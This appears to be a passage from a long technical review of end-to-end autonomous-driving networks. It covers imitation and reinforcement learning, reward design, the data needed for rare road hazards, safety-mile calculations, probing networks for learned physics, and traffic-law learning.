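To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, let it act with various subsets, and kept the inputs that led to good results. In two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to separate the causes from the misleading cue. Their method outperformed hiding inputs at random, the kind of remedy that Bansal and colleagues used, but de Haan and colleagues did not try it on driving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan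 and colleagues had themselves added the misleading cue to the tasks. The method in that paper deals only with networks that repeat the previous action, but it needs no trial runs during training.

### Practice and written rewards

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator without being given the right action. A program calculates a reward at each step, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. From the start, the training data includes the results of the network's own errors, including crashes that would be unacceptable on a road. But people have to write the reward, and the network may learn to get a high reward in ways they did not intend.

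*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with Roach, an earlier driving model. Its reward added up points for matching the desired speed, position and direction. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collected points at every step. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. Some networks learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Many of them stopped doing this later in training, but still approached green lights unusually slowly.

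Jaeger and colleagues replaced that reward with this one:

rₜ = RCₜ · Π pₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in the current step. Each pₜ is a factor that equals 1 if the car keeps a particular rule and less than 1 if it breaks it, and Π means that the program multiplies these factors together. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a speeding car that covered 0.2% of the route in one step would get 0.1 instead of 0.2. Serious violations end the run. T is an extra deduction, which is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. A whole route is worth 100 points, so a car that crashes halfway loses 1 point and the 50 it could still have earned. Waiting at a light earns nothing, because the car covers none of the route.

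Under this formula, the car may exceed the speed limit to avoid a collision, because speeding only reduces the reward while a collision ends it. People chose this ranking of values, and anyone can read it and dispute it. ChauffeurNet's penalties for collisions and leaving the road are explicit knowledge of the same kind. Such models therefore do have some law and ethics written into them.

However, only the training program contains these rules explicitly. The finished network's knowledge from them is implicit, like anything it learned from recordings, so engineers who want to rank the rules differently have to change the reward and train the network again.

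Jaeger and colleagues trained their model, CaRL, on 300 million simulated steps, which took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. CaRL scored 64 out of 100 in CARLA, where the score combines the share of the route completed with deductions for violations. Roach scored 22, and a model that copies a rule-based driver scored 62. The rule-based driver itself scored 73, but it had the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which kind of hazard was coming.

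In nuPlan, a simulator built on real driving data, the benefit of practice was clearer. Diffusion Planner, an imitation model, scored 89.6 when other cars replayed their recorded paths, but 82.7 when they reacted to it. CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6. A rule-based planner still beat both models, scoring 92.8 and 92.1. All of CaRL's results come from simulation with perfect information about the surroundings, and in CARLA it trained in the same towns where it was tested. It also often missed motorway exits.

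### Learning from copies of itself

In self-play, copies of one network drive many of the cars in the simulation and learn from meeting each other. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called GIGAFLOW, which generates 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The network practised over 1.6 billion kilometres and never trained on human driving. According to a summary by Weights & Biases, *Does self-play RL solve self-driving?*, the simulated cars have different settings, such as how willing they are to run a red light. The network therefore meets careless drivers as well as careful ones.

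Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report the best results to date on three driving benchmarks, including tests on recorded real-world scenes, and an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. No imitation model described so far comes near that figure. The result shows that a network can learn to avoid collisions without seeing a human do it. However, the figure applies only to simulated traffic, and a car on a public road has to deal with people and objects that the simulator doesn't include.

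*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to repeat this result. It describes networks trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to use them on real roads. The networks nearly always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on two standard benchmarks. They ignored stop signs and exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights. They also relied too much on other cars to cooperate, which makes sense in a simulation where most other drivers are copies of the same network.

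Human drivers may not react as those copies do. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that networks trained only to maximise a reward can become unpredictable to people, and adds a second reward for driving in ways that a model of human behaviour rates as likely. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tests how much human driving data such a correction needs. With 100 training maps and no human data, the network caused collisions at a rate of 28.9% when driving among cars that follow a simple written formula. Adding 30 minutes of human driving lowered the rate to 16.8%, while adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8%. Increasing the number of maps to 1,000 helped more than adding human data, lowering the rate to 5.8% without any.

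Most of these networks receive a ready-made description of the scene, so they don't have to detect cars in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) partly addresses this limitation with a simulator that renders each car's camera view, running at 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. It combines self-play with DAgger because reinforcement learning directly from images needs far more practice. The paper reports that the resulting skill transfers to real-world sensor data after a light adjustment of the perception part.

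## Estimating how much driving data rare situations require

A network depends on recordings of real driving to learn about anything a simulator leaves out, such as a mattress in the lane. How much data it needs depends on how rare the situation is and how much the network can apply from what it learned in other situations. Developers can measure rarity at least roughly, but the main dispute is over how much the network can apply from other situations.

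### How rare the situations are

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs for unusual situations. Waymo used written rules and a vision-language model to pick out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed these and kept about 30%, or roughly 0.03% of all miles.

Two similar figures describe the same dataset. Waymo's competition web page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives a frequency below 0.003% for the same 4,021 clips, without explaining why this is ten times lower than the figure in the paper by Xu and colleagues. The paper shows its arithmetic, so 0.03% is the safer figure. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) states that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. This is not a second measurement, because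 it cites Xu and colleagues, and it describes their figure differently. Waymo counted miles rather than time, and it looked for unusual situations, which may or may not be dangerous.

The supplement to the paper's conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), lists the search criteria. They include flooded roads, cyclists losing control and debris such as a large box, but also merging on a freeway, which many commuters do every day. Hard braking by the car ahead is not unusual, but it can be more dangerous than any of these.

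We can convert such a share into a number of examples using the hypothetical fleet in *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024). Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz both work at Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their fleet has a million cars that each drive one hour a day, or 365 million hours a year in total. If 0.03% of miles is also about 0.03% of driving time, the fleet would record nearly 20 million unusual 20-second clips a year. At 0.003%, it would still record about 2 million.

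That large amount of data covers all kinds of unusual situations combined. Suppose a car meets a mattress in its lane once in a million hours of driving (an invented figure). The fleet would then record 365 such encounters a year. It would record an event that happens once in a billion hours about once every 2.7 years.

### The heavy tail and the curse of rarity

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about one in 292 million, so a million tickets have only a 0.3% chance of including a grand-prize winner. Severe crashes are similar because they are rare per mile but matter most.

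Koopman also calls the long tail of driving a heavy tail. It contains a huge number of different rare events, and any one of them is probably missing from the training data. Some of these events only combine familiar things in a new way. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The training data may include thousands of people, poles and stop signs but nobody with a hand on a stop sign's pole.

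Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a car with 1,000 weaknesses, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours of driving. Together the weaknesses cause one failure per million hours, so a fleet that drives a million hours a day has one failure a day. Mobileye's target with carmakers is one failure per ten million hours, which means fixing about 900 of the weaknesses. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years.

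That estimate is too low on its own assumptions, because it treats nearly every day as bringing a new failure. Each fix makes failures rarer, and once only 200 weaknesses remain, the average wait for the next failure is five days. The waits add up to about 2,300 days, or more than six years, even if every fix works immediately and causes no new problem. But if a single weakness caused 90% of the failures, one fix would be enough. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows the shape of the real tail.

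In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is not the shape of the tail but that safety-critical events are rare and involve many variables, so most training data contains very little information about them. At each training step, a program estimates from a batch of examples how to change the weights. Liu and Feng compare the variance, a measure of random error, of an estimate that uses the whole batch with that of an estimate that uses only the critical examples. If critical examples make up a share p of the data, the variance of the whole-batch estimate is at least 1/p times that of the other. For p = 0.03%, 1/p is about 3,300.

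Liu and Feng's proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to the change the network needs. This suits their intended task, training simulated cars to force a self-driving car into dangerous encounters, but is less suitable for a driving network, which still has to learn ordinary lane-keeping. They also point out that as a car gets safer, it has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

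### Mobileye's bound

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, estimate how much data this kind of noise makes necessary. They analyse a small imaginary network with one hidden layer. In 90% of its training examples it sees a common situation with two equally correct answers, and the recording shows one of them at random. A driver who could pass an obstacle on either side is a real case of this. The other 10% consists of many rare situations, each with one correct answer. The argument then runs as follows:

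1. A rare situation that makes up a share p of the data appears about pT times in T training examples. Each time, training moves the weights a small step in the same useful direction, so the total progress is proportional to pT.
2. Each common example also moves the weights, one way if the recorded driver went left and the other way if the driver went right. These steps cancel on average but rarely cancel exactly. As with T tosses of a coin, the surplus on one side is typically about √T.
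3. The inputs have d dimensions, so a random step spreads over d directions. Only about 1/√d of it falls along the direction that the rare situation needs, which leaves a disturbance of about √(T/d).
4. The network learns the rare situation reliably only if the progress is at least as large as the disturbance, so pT must be at least √(T/d).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the bound, apart from a constant factor:

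T ≥ 1/(d·p²)

If d = 1,000, a situation that makes up one in a million examples requires a billion training examples, about 1,000 of which show it. A situation ten times rarer requires 100 billion, about 10,000 of which show it. The total is a hundred times larger because the network needs ten times as many examples of the rarer situation, and that situation appears one-tenth as often.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then apply this to a whole tail of situations. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common rare situation is proportional to i^(−β), where a smaller β means a heavier tail. The total share of situations that the network has not yet learned then shrinks in proportion to:

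T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

Cutting the unlearned share to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much data when β = 2 (an exponent of −0.25) and ten billion times as much when β = 1.25 (an exponent of −0.1). The paper does not measure β for driving.

### How far the bound applies to real driving

The imaginary network cannot apply what it learns in one rare situation to another, because its designers chose the correct answer for each one arbitrarily. Real road hazards have more in common. A car should stop or go round whether the obstacle is a mattress, a ladder or a fallen box. Suppose 100 kinds of obstacle each make up one in 100 million examples, and the network learns a single response that works for all of them. Together they make up one in a million examples, which reduces the data requirement by a factor of 10,000 under the bound's formula. Applying the same response can also be a mistake, as in Koopman's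 two stop-sign scenes, where the right response to one is wrong for the other.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz pointed out in 2024 that an unusual vehicle is much more likely to appear somewhere in the image than directly in front of the car. If developers also train the network to detect every vehicle in view, it can learn about the unusual one from sightings at the roadside. The two acknowledge that such a network is still end-to-end. UniAD gets this kind of extra training from its chain of detection and prediction tasks.

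The bound also assumes that rare situations appear in training only as often as they do on the road, but developers can include them more often. If they raise a situation's share of the training examples from one in a million to one in a thousand, the required number of training steps falls by a factor of a million. They still have to find the examples, but finding 1,000 examples of a situation that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving, rather than a hundred times as much. Including rare situations too often could cause other errors, such as leading the network to mistake shadows for mattresses.

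The noise in the derivation comes from recordings that show only one of several good paths. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes training a planner on several scored paths for each scene instead. If the paths to the left and right of an obstacle both get high scores, the driver's choice between them no longer pushes the weights in opposite directions.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also support their case with the Chinchilla law, a formula for how language models improve with size and data. They put its exponent below 0.1 and calculate that cutting the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced the law and gives an exponent of 0.28 for data. That exponent applies only to the part of the loss above a fixed floor, and cutting that part a hundredfold takes about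 14 million times as much data. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), does give an exponent of 0.095, but its formula has no floor.

This mistake does not affect the derivation, and 0.28 is close to the 0.25 that the bound gives for β = 2. But correcting it removes the evidence for the most alarming version of the argument. Mobileye also has a commercial interest, because it sells a design built from separate subsystems, and the article ends by directing readers to the company's own approach to the problem. Still, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say their analysis does not mean end-to-end learning can't work. They argue against the strategy of simply collecting more data, and that argument is reasonable.

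### What happens when developers add more data

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained an NVIDIA network on ten amounts of driving, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The network received camera images, the car's current motion and a command for turns or lane changes, and it planned three seconds ahead. They measured the distance between the end of its planned path and the end of the recorded one. With the error after 16 hours set to roughly 1, their results fit this formula, in which h is the number of hours:

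error = 0.543 + 1.358·h^(−0.396)

The second term shrinks by about a quarter with each doubling of the data. But at 8,192 hours the formula gives an error of 0.581, of which 0.543 is a constant that more data cannot reduce. Naumann and colleagues calculate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates may be too low, because when they fitted the formula to the smaller datasets, it predicted that 4,793 hours would reach an error that had actually required 8,192.

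The floor depends partly on the network, however. A larger version reached the same error with about 3,000 hours. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) provides more evidence from the CARLA simulator. A planner that outputs a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while one that refines random noise into a path kept improving steadily up to the largest dataset. A plateau in one design therefore does not show that more data would fail to improve another.

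These averages are also a poor guide to rare situations, since 91.8% of NVIDIA's data was lane-keeping. Performance on lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, improved more slowly, with an exponent of −0.348 compared with −0.413 for lane-keeping. The network's closed-loop driving stopped improving much earlier. In simulated highway driving with little traffic, the distance it covered before leaving the road rose until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around a kilometre. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) also reports that performance measured against recordings improved steadily with more data, while closed-loop performance did not improve indefinitely.

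Waymo got a more encouraging result with much more data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, on data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They found that, for the best results from a given amount of computing power C, the number of weights should grow as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computing power therefore calls for about 4.3 times as many weights and 2.8 times as many examples. These exponents describe how to divide computing power between model size and data, so they are not comparable with NVIDIA's, which describe how fast errors fall.

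In Waymo's closed-loop simulations, failures fell as the computing budget grew. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed this pattern because they compared models of different designs, while Waymo changed only the scale. But NVIDIA also kept to one simple design and still found a plateau, so that can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that Waymo's models received a finished description of the road and surrounding traffic, while NVIDIA's worked from camera images in a simulator that looks different from real roads. Waymo also counted a run as a failure if the car travelled much more or much less distance than the human driver, even without a collision. Its result is good evidence that scale improves driving in general, but it doesn't measure performance on rare hazards separately.

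### Finding or making rare scenes

Waymo's search shows that developers can look for rare situations rather than wait for them to accumulate by chance in a training set. The automatic stage reduced 6.4 million miles to under 7,000, few enough for people to review. Tesla has proposed finding useful examples by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did. Liu and Feng note that the published literature gives no details of how well this works. Such searches can only find situations that some car has already encountered.

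Seyam and colleagues created the missing scenes instead. They first examined why two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crashed in simulation. In about 96% of the collisions, the network had detected the other vehicle but still planned badly, so they retrained only the planning stage. For each planner, a program searched for movements of one other car that would cause a crash. A second program looked for a safe escape path and discarded the 15% of cases where none existed. A video generator turned 50 of the remaining scenes into realistic camera footage, and the escape path served as the planner's training target. The researchers repeated the new scenes eight times and mixed them with ordinary driving, so that they made up about 13.6% of the training examples.

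This reduced SparseDrive's collision rate in a separate set of simulated emergencies from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%, while ordinary driving stayed about as good. Both planners learned a lot from 50 well-chosen scenes, which is evidence against reading Mobileye's bound to mean that only vast amounts of data can help. The choice of scenes mattered too. Scripted emergencies not aimed at a particular planner lowered DiffusionDrive's rate only to 34.3%, and scenes aimed at SparseDrive lowered it to 30.8%. Developers may therefore have to generate new scenes whenever they change the network.

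The remaining collision rates are far too high for public roads, although the tests consist entirely of emergencies. Each generated scene contained one hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would help with an obstacle such as a mattress.

To create a scene with a mattress on the road, either a person has to think of it or a generator has to have learned what mattresses on roads look like. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that driving-video generators improve predictably with longer training, and that training on the same recordings again works about as well as training on new ones. These results concern overall video quality, and rare situations are as scarce in the generator's training data as in the planner's. Even the right examples may not be enough. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to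 correct a bad behaviour. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes this worse, but calls that speculation.

### How many miles it takes to prove safety

Showing that a car is safe requires a separate calculation. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a self-driving car had exactly that rate, λ, the chance that it would drive n miles without a death would be:

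P = e^(−λn)

To claim with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than that, its developer needs enough miles without a death to bring this chance down to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/λ, or 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the developer needs about 435 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Mobileye's hypothetical million cars, at 30 miles per hour, would need about nine days. But if people supervise those cars, the miles show only how safe the car and driver are together. Strictly, the developer must also start the count again after each major change to the network, unless it can show that the old miles still apply.

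The calculation also shows that a training set contains few if any fatal crashes, the most important outcome to avoid. Waymo's 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles, and at the average American rate that much driving would include 0.06 deaths, so a network trained on it has to learn to avoid fatal crashes almost entirely from driving without them.

Even 275 million miles without a death would not show that the car can handle a mattress, since it might have encountered very few. To show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 100 such encounters, a developer needs 299 consecutive encounters without a failure. At one mattress per million hours, that takes 299 million hours of driving, or about ten months for the million-car fleet. A developer can stage 299 encounters on a test track in far less time, but must then show that they are varied enough to represent real ones.

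## Finding out what physics the model has learned

A developer who stages 299 mattress encounters on a dry test track learns little about the same encounter on ice, unless the network has learned how grip affects stopping distance. Researchers can check for this kind of knowledge by changing one physical factor and seeing how the plan changes, by looking for physical quantities among the network's internal values, or by testing a network's predictions of what happens next. The results depend heavily on what the training recordings contained.

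### What ordinary recordings can teach

The physics of driving has four parts: how the car moves and grips the road, how other road users move, where objects are while something hides them, and what things are made of.

Every second of a recording shows how the car moved in response to the driver's steering and braking, but ordinary recordings seldom include driving at the limits of grip.

Examples of how other vehicles move are just as plentiful. The next few frames show where each vehicle went, so training corrects a model with a forecasting task, such as UniAD, on every vehicle it tracks. If a network only learns to copy the driver, training corrects it on another vehicle's motion only when that vehicle affected what the driver did.

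If a cyclist passes behind a parked van, the recording usually shows her reappearing, and a careful driver may have slowed down while she was hidden. A network can learn from both if it receives past frames or has a memory. DAVE-2 had neither, so it could not keep track of a hidden cyclist.

Recordings reveal least about materials. A camera does not measure weight or hardness, and recordings include few collisions that would show either. Drivers go over plastic bags and steer round rocks, so a network can learn to treat the two differently by their appearance, but that won't help with a bag that has a rock inside. A puddle and a flood can also look alike, and a driver who turns back leaves no record of how deep the water was. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of video generators, points out that if a video does not determine an object's momentum or kinetic energy, nobody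 can recover them from the network's internal values.

### Why a good imitator can ignore friction

With the brakes fully applied, a car on a level road needs at least this distance to stop:

d = v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), and μ is the friction coefficient, which measures how well the tyres grip. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the distance is about 14 metres when μ is 0.7. When μ is 0.1, roughly the value for ice, the distance is about 98 metres.

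Autoware's safe-distance equation uses the same physics, with a deceleration a in place of μg. It is correct only if the tyres can achieve that deceleration, so even a written rule depends on information about friction.

Suppose a driver brakes gently from 50 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared. She stops in 48 metres, which requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.2. She could brake the same way on dry and wet asphalt, and a network that ignores friction would match both recordings. On ice the tyres can slow the car at only about 1 metre per second squared, so a car following the same plan would slide about 50 metres past the intended stopping point.

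Drivers slow down in snow, so winter recordings contain some information about friction. But the recordings show how cautious people were, which may not match how much caution the road required.

Cameras can provide useful cues about grip. *AnyNav* (2025) describes a network for off-road driving that estimates friction from images. Its estimates drop sharply where grass changes to ice or asphalt to sand. Its developers built equations of vehicle motion into the training, which gave the network a training signal about friction that plain imitation does not provide.

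### Changing one physical factor

In simulation, researchers can run the same scene twice and change only the grip. *TC-Driver* (2022) reports a racing test of this kind with 21 friction values, which averaged 0.2 below the normal value and were mostly outside the training range. An end-to-end network trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 20 of the 21 runs. By the ratios in the paper, a network that also received a planned path crashed in about three runs, and a controller with hand-written physics crashed in about eight. The controller's equations were correct, but they still used the normal friction value. Racing cars drive close to the limit of grip, so the same error would matter less in ordinary traffic.

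An overall success rate can hide a failure to respond to friction. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares two networks on 64 unseen scenes. One had trained partly on wet roads and received weather information, while the other had trained only on dry roads. On a moderately wet road, their success rates were 77.9% and 78.0%.

The researchers also calculated the deceleration each car would have needed at its most dangerous moment to avoid a crash. For the network with wet-road training, the average fell from 37.1 metres per second squared on the dry road to 27.8 on the wet one. For the other network, it rose from 50.2 to 58.7. The first network therefore drove more carefully on the wet road, but neither looks safe by this measure, because tyres on the wet road can deliver only about 8.4.

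*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) similarly reports that networks trained on both asphalt and ice drove better when grip changed abruptly than networks trained only on asphalt. Networks can apparently learn to respond to friction when it varies in their training.

### Reading physical quantities inside the network

Another method, called probing, looks for physical quantities in the network's hidden layers. A researcher freezes the driving network, runs it on many scenes and records the values h in one layer. She then fits a simple formula:

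ŷ = w·h + b

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b so that ŷ comes as close as possible to a quantity she already knows, such as the distance to the car ahead, its speed or the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). If the formula also works on new scenes, the layer contains that quantity in a form that is easy to read out.

A probe can succeed without showing that the network has learned any physics. If the network's input already lists the speed of every vehicle, finding speed in a hidden layer shows little, so the researcher should compare the result with a probe fitted to the raw input. A probe may also rely on the appearance of the scene. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* checks its probes for speed, direction and gravity by replacing a wooden floor with a checkerboard, a ball with a can and an overhead view with a side view. For a driving network,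 a researcher could fit a probe for distance on daytime motorways and test it in a town at night.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues tested whether networks encode the future positions of other vehicles. They divided the area around the car into 12.5-metre squares and fitted probes to predict which square a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In a network trained by imitation, these probes did better than probes fitted to the raw input, and the advantage grew until the training set reached about 10,000 scenes. The advantage was larger for vehicles going straight than for turning ones.

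Before collisions, however, the probe's signal became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in a second, about the same distance it needs for an emergency stop at a friction coefficient of 0.7, so even an immediate reaction would leave no margin.

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the quantity. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that the internal values of video generators can reveal whether a motion is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate break the laws of physics. The weights on ALVINN's laser input were similarly misleading.

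Jeon and colleagues therefore altered the internal values directly. They shifted the values for another vehicle in the direction that the probe associated with a different future position, then checked whether the car's plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation network, 37 of 58 for a network trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a model that forecasts the paths of many vehicles. This is good evidence that the predictions affect the plans. But the researchers used another probe to read the new plans instead of having the car carry them out, and all three networks received lists of objects rather than camera images.

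*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the idea to UniAD and two other camera-based models. It describes training a separate program to detect upcoming collisions and rule violations from each model's frozen internal values and measuring how many seconds of warning this gives.

### Accurate prediction without the law

A world model is a network trained to predict how a scene will develop, often as video. Knowing physical laws would help with that task, but a model might predict accurately without having learned them.

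Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested what physics video generators learn from simple simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. They trained generators of several sizes on 30,000 to 3 million videos for each kind of motion. Each generator received the first three frames and produced the rest. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest generator in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 when sizes and speeds were within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. With sizes or speeds outside that range, its error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger network reliably reduced it.

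Generators trained only on fast balls tended to speed up slow ones. When the training set also included mirrored videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" generalisation, because the network imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. A generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square, because it matched examples by colour before shape.

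The networks did much better with new combinations of familiar things. The researchers used eight types of object, four at a time, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged 67% of the videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal when the training set had 6 combinations, but only 10% when it had 60. The networks also handled unseen collision speeds well if the training examples included both lower and higher speeds. A driving network may therefore cope with an unfamiliar mix of ordinary speeds and vehicles but fail on ice if all its training was on roads with good grip.

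Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a model can make near-perfect predictions without learning the underlying law. They trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its answers. Under Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance, but the search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. The search did find the correct law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

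The network's design may explain part of this failure. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate codes, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Its map of space was still distorted after training. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, and their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, its internal values came to represent forces. These results matter for driving models that write their actions as coded tokens, although Liu and colleagues tested only orbits and simple waves.

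### Tests of driving world models

Developers use driving world models to generate training scenes and test planners, so a planner can inherit the world models' errors. Testing a world model does not directly show what a separate driving network has learned.

*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video models on emergency braking and lane changes. It linked the CARLA simulator to an engineering model of tyres and suspension, and varied speed, vehicle and friction. Friction coefficients ranged from 0.85 for dry asphalt to 0.50 for wet stone, and ice was not included. At 108 km/h on wet stone, stopping took more than 90 metres, consistent with the braking formula's 92 metres.

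Ten of the 12 models scored within 20% of the true videos on the vehicle's path. No model reached 92% of the true videos' score on whether the motion stayed within the grip limit and changed correctly with the conditions. One model, Epona, was especially good at getting the order right as conditions changed, but its motion stayed within the grip limit in only 39% of the frames that counted, compared with 90% for the true videos. Models that made better-looking videos did not reliably have better physics.

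The four driving models in this test, including Epona and the top-ranked DrivingWorld, received the car's true path or positions as input, so much of the physics the scores are meant to measure was already in the input. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) calls physical tests "inherently meaningless" when the input determines the motion. It instead measures whether momentum and energy behave correctly when several objects move in the generated video.

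Another model, Cosmos 3 Nano, avoided this problem because it received only the first frame and a caption. Training on VehDyn's varied videos again improved the response to changing conditions. The model's score for following the right trend rose from 0.543 to 0.746, compared with 0.803 for the true videos.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested nine video generators on 319 pairs of instructions for driving and robot-arm scenes. The instructions in each pair differed in one physical detail, such as whether a car beside a van accelerates or brakes hard. A vision-language model judged whether the two resulting videos differed as physics predicts. No generator scored above 52%. The average was 40.4% for changes in force or degree, such as harder braking, but only 14.2% for changes in surface friction. Cai and colleagues suggest that the generators respond to changes that are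 easy to see. Some failures may also come from misinterpreting the text, since the instructions were given in words. In *WorldLens* (2025), six driving world models averaged only 2.3 to 2.6 out of 10 for physical plausibility.

Researchers need a separate test for how a model handles hidden objects. *LikePhys* (2025) shows video models pairs of simulated videos that differ only in whether they obey physics, and checks which video the model rates as more likely. Researchers could use the same design with a pair of videos in which a cyclist passes behind a van, then comes out on the other side in one video and vanishes in the other.

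Simulated examples may help fill the gaps. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) describes training a model on about equal numbers of simulated and real clips, and reports that it was more physically consistent than rival models on unusual paths.

### Telling implicit knowledge from a shortcut

Defenders of end-to-end driving can reply that a network, like a human driver, does not need a readable law of physics. Kepler predicted the paths of the planets before Newton explained them. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws. Such regularities may be enough for a car that stays within the conditions it trained on. Failing to find a formula inside a network therefore does not prove that the network will drive badly.

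The network still has to respond to the physical cause rather than to something that usually accompanies it. In winter recordings, white fields and slippery roads tend to appear together. To separate them, a tester could simulate a dry, cleared road between snowy fields, and then an icy road between green ones. A network that has learned about grip should leave more room to brake on the icy road, while one that relies on white fields will leave more on the dry road. The ice has to be detectable, through its shine or slipping wheels, because no driver can allow for ice without some sign of it.

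Jeon and colleagues found what looks like a shortcut of this kind when they removed all other vehicles from their scenes. Their networks left the road more often, even though driving should have become easier. The networks apparently relied on the presence of traffic, perhaps because nearly all their training scenes contained it.

The size of the response matters too. If friction falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the stopping distance from 50 km/h doubles from 14 to 28 metres. If friction stays at 0.7 and the speed doubles, the distance rises to 56 metres. A network that brakes only slightly earlier in both cases has learned to adjust in the right direction but may still hit the mattress.

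A network that gets the distances right at every friction value in VehDyn, from 0.50 to 0.85, may still fail on ice, where friction can be 0.1. Its developer would have to test it there too, or use a separate system to limit the car's speed on ice.

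## Finding out what traffic law and ethics the model has learned

Drivers stop at a stop sign at an empty junction because the law requires it, even though nothing physically prevents them from driving on. Recordings show that some drivers stopped and others did not, but not that the law required them to stop. A network trained to imitate the recordings can therefore learn only how often drivers obey the law.

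### The stop sign

A car may never come to a complete stop even though its network has copied the recorded driving correctly. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 recorded drivers cross the stop line at 3 mph and five come to a complete stop. If a network outputs a single speed and trains on squared error, its best output is 2.985 mph. With absolute error, it is 3 mph. A network that outputs probabilities can learn that one driver in 200 stops, but if the program picks the most likely action, the car rolls through every time.

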